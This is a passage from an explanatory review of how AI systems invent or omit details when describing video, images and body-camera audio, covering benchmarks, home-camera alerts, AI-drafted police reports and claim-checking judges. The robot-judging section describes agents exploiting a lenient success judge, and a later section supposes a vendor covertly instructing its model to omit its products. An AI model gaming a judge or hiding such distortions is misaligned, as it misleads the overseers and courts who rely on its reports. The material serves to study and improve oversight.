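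In the same study, factual errors and omissions were negatively correlated among rejected windows (−0.52) but almost uncorrelated among all windows (−0.01). A window is rejected only if it has some error, so a rejected window without an omission must have an error of another kind. An operator who looked only at rejected windows could wrongly conclude that reducing omissions would cause more factual errors.

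### What a reader can learn from a video description

Another way to measure omission is to have a reader answer questions from the description alone, as in *CaptionQA*. Qiu, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,000 multiple-choice questions for *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report*, covering 1,000 clips of physical events such as collisions and spills. The reader, GPT-5.6, can also choose "Not Mentioned". The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the sum of the two published figures.

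| Model that wrote the description | Correct | Not mentioned | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniFysics-Captioner | 50.9% | 44.4% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.6% | 53.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.1% | 70.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 71.3% | 2.5% |

Descriptions failed mostly by leaving things out. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions supported an answer, that answer was wrong about 8% of the time. Some of the questions concern sound, so the omission figures don't measure vision alone. The test can't detect an invented event that no question covers, so the low share of wrong answers doesn't show how often descriptions invent events overall.

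Qiu and colleagues reduced omissions with a system that re-examines parts of a video before describing it. A planning model first processes a copy of the video that takes less compute to process, then selects short intervals and sends the original footage of each to other models with specific questions. It can send further questions based on their answers. The system scored 53.0%, compared with 28.9% when Qwen3-Omni, its main component, described the video in one pass.

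Some of that gain may not carry over to other uses, because the planner's instructions include a "QA-trap checklist" of details covered by tests like this one. The planner may also still miss events that are hard to notice in the lightweight copy. Even so, choosing where to look is a sensible answer to the sampling problem, because it puts the extra frames where something seems to be happening.

### Actions guessed from the setting

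A video model may infer an action from the setting rather than from what people do. If it sees players on a basketball court, it may report a game when they are only stretching.

*MASH-VLM* (2025) introduced UNSCENE, a test of this with 1,320 videos and 4,078 questions. Some videos show an action in an unusual setting, and others show a setting with no human action. The second group is especially useful for detecting inventions, because any human action a model reports there must be invented. For example, if a model reports a game on an empty court, the sight of the court probably caused the error.

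*EventHallusion* (2024) tests the same habit with rare events. It contains 109 videos of rare events, 193 that mix rare and common ones, and 95 with questions that suggest something the video doesn't show, according to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026). In one example, three older models were asked about a video of a woman lifting weights, and all three answered that no accident or unexpected event had happened. One added that she was using "proper form and technique". That answer would suit almost any weightlifting video, so it would be wrong when an overseer most needed a warning.

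*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of context in a more controlled way, by inserting a clip from one video into the start, middle or end of another. It used clips that were similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the rest of the video, and made 9,000 combined videos from 1,000 originals. A language model then compared each description with a list of the events in the video.

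| Model | Described events that were invented | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

Errors on individual events accumulate over a whole description. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented fewer than one event in ten, but 44% of its descriptions contained at least one invented event and 57% omitted at least one real event.

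Lee and colleagues blame a "narrative prior", a tendency to tell a coherent story at the expense of what the video shows. The evidence for this in the table is mixed. Gemini, GPT-4o and Video-LLaVA omitted the inserted event more often than the original ones, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision omitted it less often.

Their direct test of the explanation doesn't separate a preference for a coherent story from the effect of weaker evidence. They gave three older models eight frames of the inserted clip alone, then eight frames of the original video plus one frame of the clip. The models omitted the inserted event more often in the second case, by 2 to 15 percentage points. But the models saw only one frame of the event in that case instead of eight, which could explain the increase by itself. Invented events also rose slightly, by 2 to 4 points, when a frame of the clip was mixed in with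 the original video.

LLaVA-OneVision left out inserted clips more often when they resembled the surrounding video. This is unexpected, because if models mainly dropped what didn't fit the story, they would leave out dissimilar clips more often. Perhaps very different scenes stand out more. If so, oversight based on these descriptions would be more likely to miss a subtle departure from routine than a dramatic one.

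More frames helped only some models report the inserted event. mPLUG-Owl3 omitted 57% of inserted events when given eight frames and 34% when given 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted about 76% in both cases. The inserted clips are at least an eighth as long as the original video, so even eight frames would usually include one from the clip. Most of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's omissions must therefore have a cause other than sampling, and a higher frame rate would not fix them.

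### Fact-by-fact labels for robot videos

Testers can define invented actions more precisely when they can list everything that happens in a video, which is feasible for short recordings of robots handling objects. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboFine-Bench, a test built from 500 such recordings. People reviewed a step-by-step description of each recording, and the researchers split the descriptions into 11,631 facts, about 23 per video. These include which arm moved, where it touched the object and in which direction it turned.

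A VLM describes the video, and a language model compares the description with the facts. Suppose one fact is that the left arm lifts a red cup by its handle. Saying only that the left arm lifts a cup is a partial match, saying that the right arm lifts it is a contradiction, and leaving out the lift is an omission. If the description adds that the robot then wiped the table, which it never did, that claim is labeled a hallucination.

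The scores, which are based on the labels, measure factual consistency, coverage and avoidance of invented actions. Higher scores are better in this table. The models did two versions of the task, one with only the video and one with the robot's instruction as well.

| Model | Coverage: video only | Coverage: with instruction | Avoiding invented actions: video only | Avoiding invented actions: with instruction |
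|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFine-VLM | 71.5 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.8 | 72.1 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 63.7 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5 | 62.7 | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 55.1 | 59.1 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 54.3 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 92.8 |

Most of the models rarely invented actions but missed many details. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tied on invented actions when given only the video, but GPT-5.4 covered noticeably more of the facts.

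Giving models the instruction reduced invented actions in most of them, and greatly in Qwen3-VL-Plus. This seems to conflict with the experience of Pan and colleagues, who hid the user's instruction from their captioner because it caused inventions. The difference may arise because the recordings come from collections of demonstrations, in which the robot presumably does what the instruction asks most of the time. A model that assumes the robot followed the instruction will then usually be right, but the same assumption would hide a failure. These results are therefore no reason to give a describer the instruction when the question is whether the robot followed it.

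Hu and colleagues made RoboFine-VLM by training Qwen3.5-Plus on 47,159 detailed descriptions that a model had drafted and people had corrected. With the video alone, coverage rose by 16 points and the score for avoiding invented actions rose by almost four. In Min and colleagues' experiment, training on detailed human captions made two small models less truthful. RoboFine-VLM is far larger and learned a narrower task, so it may have been able to detect more of the details it was learning to describe.

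The score for invented actions doesn't count other kinds of invented details. Hu and colleagues explain that their list of actions is complete, so an extra action must be false. Their lists of other facts, such as where objects lay at the start, are incomplete, so an unlisted detail may be true. A description could invent a second cup on the table without losing points.

### Judging whether a robot succeeded

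Developers also use VLMs to decide whether a robot completed its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove. In one attempt, its gripper closes on empty air beside the handle. After a repair, the robot lifts the pot, but the task succeeds only if the pot also reaches the burner and stays upright, which a picture of the pot in the gripper can't show.

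The survey reports results from FailBench, a test of 13 VLM-based detectors that judge whether robots handled objects successfully. The best detector had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of successes a detector passes and the share of failures it rejects.

An operator can't judge from this figure alone whether a detector is safe to use. A detector that passes 95% of successes and rejects 59% of failures scores 0.77, and so does one that passes 59% of successes and rejects 95% of failures, but the first has a false-success rate of 41% and the second 5%. GPT-5's verdicts on the robot clips in *OSCAR* work out to 0.78 on the same measure.

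Even a low false-success rate can be too high when an agent keeps trying. Many systems in the survey run a program, ask a judge whether it worked, and revise the program until it passes. If the judge has a 10% chance of passing each failed attempt, independently each time, the chance that it passes at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the judge makes the same mistake consistently, the agent may settle on a program that exploits it. Some systems store passing programs in a library for later tasks, so one false success can affect many later runs.

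In a simulator, a program can check the result without pictures by reading the pot's exact position. Like VeriCUA's inspection of files, this check is reliable only if someone has defined success correctly. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed runs by a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the simulator's test contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had not mentioned.

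## Home cameras and police reports

Google and Amazon sell households descriptions of what their cameras recorded, which people read on their phones. Many US police officers use a related product that drafts their reports from body-camera recordings. In both cases the reader could check the text against the recording, but anyone who does so thoroughly saves little time by using the product.

### How AI writes camera alerts

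A conventional security camera sends an alert such as "motion detected", which could mean a delivery or a passing shadow. Google's *Gemini for Home* promises more detail, for example that a delivery driver is putting a package on the porch and walking away. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the system writes short and long descriptions of recorded events, and phone notifications contain the short ones. A daily summary called Home Brief covers what happened at home, and owners can search for an event in ordinary words. A later version of the page lists nine kinds of sound the system can describe, including breaking glass and gunshots.

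Google promotes these features as a way to avoid reviewing large amounts of footage. Without them, Google says, someone who comes home from work would have to scroll through a long timeline of clips or hundreds of notifications. On a store page, Google gives the example of asking what time your brother Keith was at the front door. The answer includes the time and what he was holding, "so you don't have to watch the footage to find out". An owner who doesn't watch the footage will not discover a mistake in the answer. Home Brief also selects the day's important events, so it can omit a detail that the clip's description included.

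Amazon intentionally keeps the AI-written descriptions from its Ring cameras concise. They cover only the main subject and what it is doing. Ring describes only the first few seconds of each motion event, so that it can notify the owner before the event is over. In one of Amazon's examples, people peer into a white car in the driveway. If they broke a window 20 seconds later, the description would still be true but would omit the crime. This design is reasonable for an alert, which only has to get the owner to look, but it would be poor for a record that someone reads the next morning instead of the footage.

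### Deer, raccoons and a woman named Sarah

Reviewers and customers found mistakes in Google's descriptions soon after the launch in late 2025. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* takes its title from one such mistake, a description of a dog. After the reviewer corrected the system, it reported wildlife less often, but it still sometimes mentioned a deer that was "probably" a dog. It also sent the alert "A person was seen in the family room" when the camera feed showed nobody there.

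Other users had similar trouble. Android Authority reports that one received a summary of activity in a house that had been empty for 24 hours. Another got raccoon alerts for what were obviously cats. A third user's indoor cameras misidentified the lights of a passing car as a person moving about the room.

Most of these errors are misreadings. Co-occurrence probably doesn't explain the deer, because deer rarely appear in family rooms. The word "unexpectedly" suggests that the model had detected the oddity, but its description included the deer anyway.

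Some inventions were more ordinary and so more believable. Android Authority describes a man living alone who appeared in his daily summary as Sarah, taking out the bins and walking her dogs. Another user's system reported that David, a real friend of his, had visited and vacuumed the living room, but David hadn't been there and nobody had vacuumed.

Ring blames inaccurate descriptions on causes such as poor lighting, fast movement and complex scenes. These could explain a cat reported as a raccoon, but they don't easily explain a named friend doing housework.

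None of these reports gives an error rate, and complaints from users are a biased sample. An owner who gets a false report of a stranger in the house will check the camera feed and see the mistake. If the system leaves out a real visitor, nothing prompts the owner to look. Complaints will therefore contain many inventions and few omissions, whatever the true proportions. To measure both kinds of error, someone would have to watch all the footage from a set of homes and compare it with the descriptions.

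### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells Draft One, the best-known program for drafting police reports. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how the program worked at the time. The officer selected a body-camera video. Draft One transcribed the audio, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police-report format. The officer then edited the text, swore that it was true and submitted it.

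Draft One's reports are similar to VLM descriptions in that a model turns a recording into text and other people make decisions from the text. They are not VLM descriptions themselves, because Draft One does not use the pictures. This was still true in December 2026, when Fradella and White (2026) wrote in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of US departments used it. Nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account anyone uses to settle the case.

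A program that works only from audio misses whatever nobody mentions aloud. If a suspect silently drops a bag behind a wall, the transcript won't include it. For some of these gaps, Draft One leaves prompts in the draft for details such as the suspect's appearance, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one before continuing. This is safer than letting the model guess, although the prompts can only cover details that someone knew to ask about.

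At least one rival, the startup Code Four, uses both sound and video, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Using video should help with the dropped bag, but it can also introduce the errors that VLMs make with video into the report. Footage from body-worn cameras is difficult to interpret, and David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, worries that such software will misread people's faces and body language, especially those of minorities.

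### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, said that an AI-written report had described one of their officers turning into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant explains that the software had picked up the Disney film "The Princess and the Frog", which was playing in the background. The story spread widely in January 2026 through reports such as Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

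The details are less certain than that coverage suggests. In late October, weeks before the incident that FOX 13 reported, Heber City's police chief told the city council a very similar story. According to The Park Record, he had heard it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and the film in his story was "Harry Potter". The two stories may describe the same incident. It is also unclear which product made the mistake. Heber City was testing both Draft One and Code Four, and FOX 13 doesn't say which was responsible, while Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the mistake to Draft One.

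The recording picked up words from a television, and the program treated them as part of the incident. A transcript that doesn't separate the speakers properly gives the model little information for telling background speech from the incident. Stanley cites customer reports that Draft One does worse in loud places and when unrelated conversations, such as radio chatter, interrupt.

### Why plausible errors are harder to catch

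Fradella and White describe a more worrying case, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One had written that a person carrying a concealed gun had threatened a woman's life in the past. The officer who reviewed the recording said the woman had reported "no threats or anything like that". The officer found the mistake while testing the program on an old case. Threats and guns often appear together in police reports, so this may be the same kind of error, in text, as the invented receipt on the expense form.

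Anyone can reject the frog without seeing the recording. A supervisor who reads about the threats has no such advantage. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true before the supervisor reads the draft, *a* the probability that the draft includes it if it is true, and *b* the probability that the draft includes it if it is false. After reading it, the supervisor should believe it with probability

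P(true | stated) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Suppose that *a* is 98%, *b* is 2%, and 60% of similar cases involve earlier threats. The supervisor should then be almost 99% sure that this one did. For an officer turning into a frog, *p* might be one in a billion, which makes the probability that it happened about one in 20 million. The program is equally reliable in both calculations, but the supervisor's knowledge of the world helps them reject the frog report while making a false report of threats more convincing.

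Heber City's police chief told The Park Record that its review process would catch faulty reports, because a supervisor and then the records department check each one. Those checks should catch obvious errors, such as a missing section or an officer turning into a frog, but they will do little to catch a falsely reported threat unless someone compares the report with the recording.

The officer who was there has a better chance of catching an error, but may not remember one sentence from a long conversation. A senior prosecutor in the Seattle area, quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*, warned that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". The prosecutor's office has told police not to write reports with AI. The article by Fradella and White reports that studies find AI can introduce errors even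 when officers review the drafts.

Axon lets departments test whether officers read the drafts by having Draft One insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, which the officer must remove. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies didn't want this setting. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used it in a trial and considered it a necessity. But the office found that the extra checking made the time savings less impressive, and it dropped the product. Heber City had the setting switched off, and its chief hadn't known it existed.

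Like the frog, the squirrel is obvious even to an officer who skims the draft, so removing it shows only that somebody read that far. A better test would insert believable mistakes, such as the wrong colour for a car, and count how many the officers correct. Doing this in real cases would be dangerous, because a missed mistake could end up in evidence. Departments could do it safely with recordings of closed cases, as long as the officers taking part don't know which statements are false.

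### Does checking use up the time saved?

Police departments want these products mainly because they are short of staff. Axon claims that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Heber City kept AI reports after its trials. Its police chief says in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report that used to take an hour can now take about ten minutes. He also considers the AI reports better than those his officers wrote before, partly because an officer may have to stop mid-report to answer a call.

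Controlled evidence does not support the claims about speed. In a randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports in one department, criminologists found that officers using the technology did not finish their reports any faster. Police in Anchorage reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the deputy chief as saying that they had hoped for significant savings "but we did not find that to be the case". Reviewing the drafts took up time that the program saved.

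Axon's newer product, Form One, has had problems too. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emails that Forbes obtained from police in Lafayette after seven months of testing. Form One had trouble recording names and licence plates even when people stated them clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because so many errors needed fixing.

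The reports from Heber City and Anchorage can both be accurate if officers in the two places check their drafts differently. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who had searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. The report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes to write, but the program drafted it in eight seconds. Replaying the whole recording to check the draft would have taken longer than writing the report himself. A department that saves most of an hour on such a report is probably relying on the officer's memory to check the draft.

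That may still be acceptable. Officers also relied on memory when they wrote reports themselves, and those reports contained errors and omissions. A fair comparison would check both kinds of report against the recordings and count the false statements and missing facts in each. Opinions about quality are a weaker guide, because people who read only the reports can't tell whether a well-written detail is true. Heber City's chief prefers the AI reports, while the ACLU, as quoted in Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), maintains that officers seem to recognise the AI as "a step backwards" in accuracy and usefulness. A Heber City sergeant praised Draft One for including more detail than officers remember, but those additional details also need to be checked.

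### Drafts and officers' memories

The sergeant in Oklahoma City called his draft "100% accurate", although it included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. The program may well have been right, but he could not have confirmed it from memory. If he later testified about the colour, the court might assume he remembered it from that night.

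Stanley considers this one of the most serious problems with AI reports. What people learn after an event can change their memory of it, so he argues that officers should give their own account before they see any video or other evidence. An officer also notices things a microphone can't record, such as a smell or whether somebody seemed frightened. If the report is only a summary of the recording, the court loses the officer's account as a separate source of evidence.

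Suppose, for illustration, that a program wrongly reports a threat in 5% of the cases where there was none, and that officers wrongly remember one in 10% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, both sources will be wrong in only 0.5% of those cases, so their agreement is strong evidence. If officers read the program's draft first and come to remember whatever it contains, both will be wrong in at least 5% of those cases, but their agreement would look just as convincing in court.

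Stanley's argument is based on what psychologists know about memory in general, not on an experiment with officers and AI drafts, so it doesn't establish how often drafts change officers' memories. A simple experiment could measure this. Officers would watch the same staged incident, some would review a draft containing a false detail, and all would answer questions about the incident a few weeks later.

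Stanley suggests a safer use of the technology. The officer would dictate an account, the computer would transcribe and tidy it, and the department would keep the audio with the report. This could save typing without replacing the officer's recollection, although transcription errors would remain.

### Disclosure, signatures and first drafts

If a report contains a false statement, the first draft shows whether the program or the officer wrote it. Axon's Draft One didn't keep that draft. An Axon executive told prosecutors in a webinar that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon points to its audit trail, which records who used the program, when, and on what evidence. EFF obtained examples of these records and found that they revealed little about how police used the technology. In an investigation published in July 2025,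 EFF concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI.

Departments' own procedures can hide this further. A spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that an officer typically copies the draft into a Word document, edits it there and then moves it to the records system. He presented this as a safeguard, since nobody can file a draft directly, but the edited version can't be compared with the original unless someone saves it. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that agencies had turned off tools that showed which reports AI had written.

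Two states have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's SB 180, from 2025, requires a report written wholly or partly with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and a signature confirming that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Unlike Utah's law, it requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed.

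If a police report discloses that AI drafted it, a defence lawyer knows that the recording is worth checking, but not where to look. Signing the report makes the officer responsible for it, but an officer can sincerely vouch for something false. Draft One's standard statement has the officer confirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", and the draft may have shaped that recollection.

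The first draft is more useful because it lets other people measure how well officers review it. Suppose an auditor compares 200 first drafts with their recordings and finds 50 false statements, 35 of which are gone from the final reports. The officers caught 70% of the false statements. Without the first drafts, the auditor would find the 15 that remained but wouldn't know how many the officers had corrected.

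Elsewhere, local prosecutors are issuing their own guidance on AI use in police reports. In November 2026, the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). A Michigan prosecutor urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

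In August 2025, the committee that drafts rules for the US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The draft would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards that apply to expert testimony. It would probably matter more for a camera's description offered as evidence on its own than for a police report, because an officer adopts the report and can be questioned about it. Cross-examining the officer can test their memory but can't reveal how the program arrived at a sentence.

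### Vendors with an interest in the report

In August 2026 the ACLU raised another objection, which would apply even if the programs made no mistakes. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the companies selling these programs also sell other police equipment, such as Axon's Tasers, which feature in many disputed arrests. A company could instruct its model to leave its products out of reports or describe them favourably.

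Stanley doubts that any company does this yet, but he cites a precedent for the motive. Vigilant Solutions, which makes licence-plate readers, recommended in a training slideshow that police leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells its own AI report writer. Stanley also cites Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests as an example of a company hiding its own interests in code.

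This kind of distortion would be very hard to detect in a single report, because a missing sentence about a Taser looks like any other omission. An auditor could detect it across many reports by taking recordings in which officers used a Taser, counting how often the drafts mentioned it, and comparing that rate with the rate for equipment the vendor doesn't sell. The auditor would again need the first drafts, since officers may add or remove such details themselves.

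## Checking a description claim by claim

A supervisor could catch a false statement in a police report by comparing every sentence with the recording, but few have the time. Software can make a similar comparison for scene descriptions by splitting the text into small claims and testing each one against the picture.

### The method on a short description

A language model splits the description into claims that can each be true or false independently. For each claim, the checker finds the relevant part of the image or frame of the video, tests the claim against it, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.

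Suppose a camera frame shows a loading bay. A man in a red jacket stands at the open doors of a white van, with two boxes at his feet. Behind him, pallets block a fire exit. A model writes:

> A man in a red jacket is unloading three boxes from a white van. A forklift is next to the van.

| Claim | Where the checker looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The man is wearing a red jacket | The man | Supported |
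| He is unloading the van | The man, the boxes and the van doors | Undecidable: he could be loading it |
| There are three boxes | The boxes | Contradicted: there are two |
| The van is white | The van | Supported |
| A forklift is next to the van | The floor around the van | Contradicted: the floor is empty |

Earlier or later frames might show whether the man is loading or unloading. The checker can reject the forklift claim only because the floor around the van is in view. If the frame cut off one side of the van, the checker couldn't decide that claim either.

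The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* lets undecidable claims pass, which is reasonable when training a captioner. An overseer should be stricter, because a claim with no evidence behind it may be an invention. The blocked fire exit isn't in the table because the description doesn't mention it.

### How well models find errors in real captions

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well VLMs judge descriptions one sentence at a time. People labelled about 104,000 sentences about images as correct or incorrect. Each VLM received an image and one sentence, and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100. The measure is again the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro's AUC averaged 0.80 across eight captioning models, and GPT-5's averaged 0.78.

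Better captioners made fewer errors, but their errors were harder to catch. About 27% of sentences from ShareGPT, an older captioner, were wrong, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. GPT-5-mini scored 0.82 when checking ShareGPT's captions and 0.64 when checking GPT-5's. A checker tested on an older captioner may therefore do worse when the operator upgrades to a better one.

Models were also poor at checking their own captions. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.58 on its own captions, and it gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than Llama 4's wrong sentences. Gemini 3 Pro's AUC was 0.54 on its own captions, but no other checker exceeded 0.62 on them, so much of the difficulty came from the captions. Checkers also gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct, even though the checkers had no information about where they came from.

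An operator can use such scores to filter a description. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 scored highest, 5.0% of those were wrong, but this removed most of the description. A lower cut-off keeps more of it, and statistical methods can put a limit on the errors that get through.

Finding the exact false words in a long caption is harder still. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, including 200 screenshots. Annotators corrected only the factual errors, so comparing the two versions showed which words were false. They found errors in 68% of the screenshot captions and 26% of the captions for nature photographs.

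The researchers made a second version of the test by having Gemini 3 Flash add errors to the corrected captions, changing details such as colours and numbers. GPT-5.2 then read the text without the image, and the researchers removed any errors it could spot. They ran this process twice so that the remaining errors would be hard to find without looking at the image.

Each checker received an image and its caption, and had to copy out the caption, marking the false words. The scores below are token-level F1.

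| Checker | Real errors | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Even the best checkers missed most of the real errors, and most of the words they marked as wrong were correct. The measure is strict, since a checker loses precision if it marks a whole phrase when only one word is wrong. The task also requires a model to proofread 200 words in one pass, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would judge one claim at a time. But Saito and colleagues found that models struggled to locate the false words even when told which sentence contained them. Having a checker flag a whole claim is probably safer than having it correct the wording.

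Testing a checker with planted errors could greatly overstate how much it catches. Gemini 3 Pro found 66% of the planted false words but only 10% of the real ones. Planted errors are still useful for choosing between checkers, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on both versions of the test.

Misread text was the easiest kind of real error to find. Gemini 3 Pro caught 40% of these errors and 9% of errors about the relative positions of objects. Some of the hardest errors came from assuming that things that usually appear together were all present. One caption listed a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where it usually is, and most of the checkers didn't notice that it wasn't there.

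### False citations in answers about video

A false claim about a video can look more trustworthy if it cites an exact time. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, built a system that re-examines the cited frame before showing the claim to the user. A small vision-language model captions one frame every five seconds. A language model then uses the most relevant captions to answer a question with a list of timestamped claims.

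Kumar tested it on *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute cartoon, with 12 questions that produced 40 claims. Five of the questions had false premises, such as one about the colour of a car, although no car appears in the film.

At first, the checker gave the VLM the cited frame and the claim, and prompted it to judge whether the image supported the claim. The VLM answered yes for all 40 claims, even the claim that the car was blue, and its stated reasons mostly repeated the claims. Kumar attributes this to sycophancy, which *PENDULUM* (2025) describes as contradicting the visual evidence to agree with what a user believes.

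Kumar then had the VLM caption the frame without seeing the claim, much as Pan and colleagues had hidden the user's instruction from their captioner. A three-billion-parameter language model compared this caption with the claim. The VLM could no longer simply agree with the claim, but the language model was unreliable. With a strict prompt, it flagged all 40 claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel when the caption mentioned a "squirrel character". When told to allow for paraphrase, it flagged none.

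The final design kept the blind captions but used a small natural language inference model to compare the claims with them. The model labels each pair of claim and caption as entailment (the claim follows from the caption), contradiction or neutral. A claim passes only if it follows from the caption of the cited frame or of a neighbouring one.

| Type of question | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
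| Answerable from the film | 19 | 0 |
| False premise | 14 | 11 |
| About the start or end of the film | 7 | 1 |

The three unflagged false-premise claims were true statements that didn't answer the question. Of the 11 flagged claims, seven were neutral and four were contradictions. This makes sense because a caption of a forest scene won't mention that there is no car. A checker that rejected only contradictions would have missed most of the inventions.

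The method was limited in checking claims about the start or end of the film because the system often retrieved a frame from the wrong part. A claim could be true of that frame but still answer the question wrongly.

The result for the 19 ordinary claims is weaker than it looks because the system wrote them from one VLM's captions, and the same VLM captioned the frames again for the check. If it mistook a squirrel for a rabbit the first time, it would probably do so again, and the false claim would pass. The test shows that the design can catch claims with no basis in the captions, but provides little evidence about whether it can catch errors in the captions themselves.

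A checker can still be useful when it sees the claim. The checkers in *HalDec-Bench* saw every sentence they scored, and the best could tell many wrong sentences from correct ones. They were much larger models than Kumar's, and they gave a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. A general leaning towards "yes" also doesn't lower the AUC, as long as correct sentences still score higher than wrong ones.

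### VIABLE: which errors judges miss

Blind and low-vision people often can't check an AI's answer themselves, so a judge that catches errors would be especially useful to them. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers to questions about videos of outdoor walking, indoor scenes and object handling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted errors of 12 types into correct answers, and the judge had up to two guesses to name the type.

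GPT-5.4 correctly identified the error type in 52.6% of answers with a single error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.9%, and the best of five small open models in 24.6%. These figures understate how often the judges detected an error, because a judge that detected an error but mislabeled it counts as wrong.

GPT-5.4 and Claude had the most trouble with three types of error. In the first, evidence omission, the answer left out something important that was visible. In the second, the answer contradicted itself. In the third, the assistant gave a definite answer when the footage was too unclear to settle the question and it should have asked for a better view.

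Zhao and colleagues then gave the judge visual evidence from other programs that located objects, estimated their distance and tracked them over time. The judge also worked through the error types in stages instead of giving one overall verdict. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting, and the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 3.2 to 6.4.

The staged procedure mattered more than the extra visual evidence. In a smaller test with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 29.8% with both, 25.9% without the visual evidence and 21.1% without the stages. The full method took five to nine times as long as an ordinary judge. The reported gains cover all 12 types together, so it's unclear from them whether the judges got better at noticing omissions.

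### Asking the same model again

Another approach, which *HEDGE* (2025) calls consistency-based detection, compares repeated answers from one model or answers from different models, and treats disagreement as a sign of invention. Repeated answers from one model can show that it is unsure, but not that it is consistently wrong.

In *VIABLE*, Qwen3-VL-8B was a more consistent judge than GPT-5.4 but far less accurate. It gave the same diagnosis in all three runs for 87.6% of answers, compared with 65.9% for GPT-5.4, but was accurate only 24.6% of the time.

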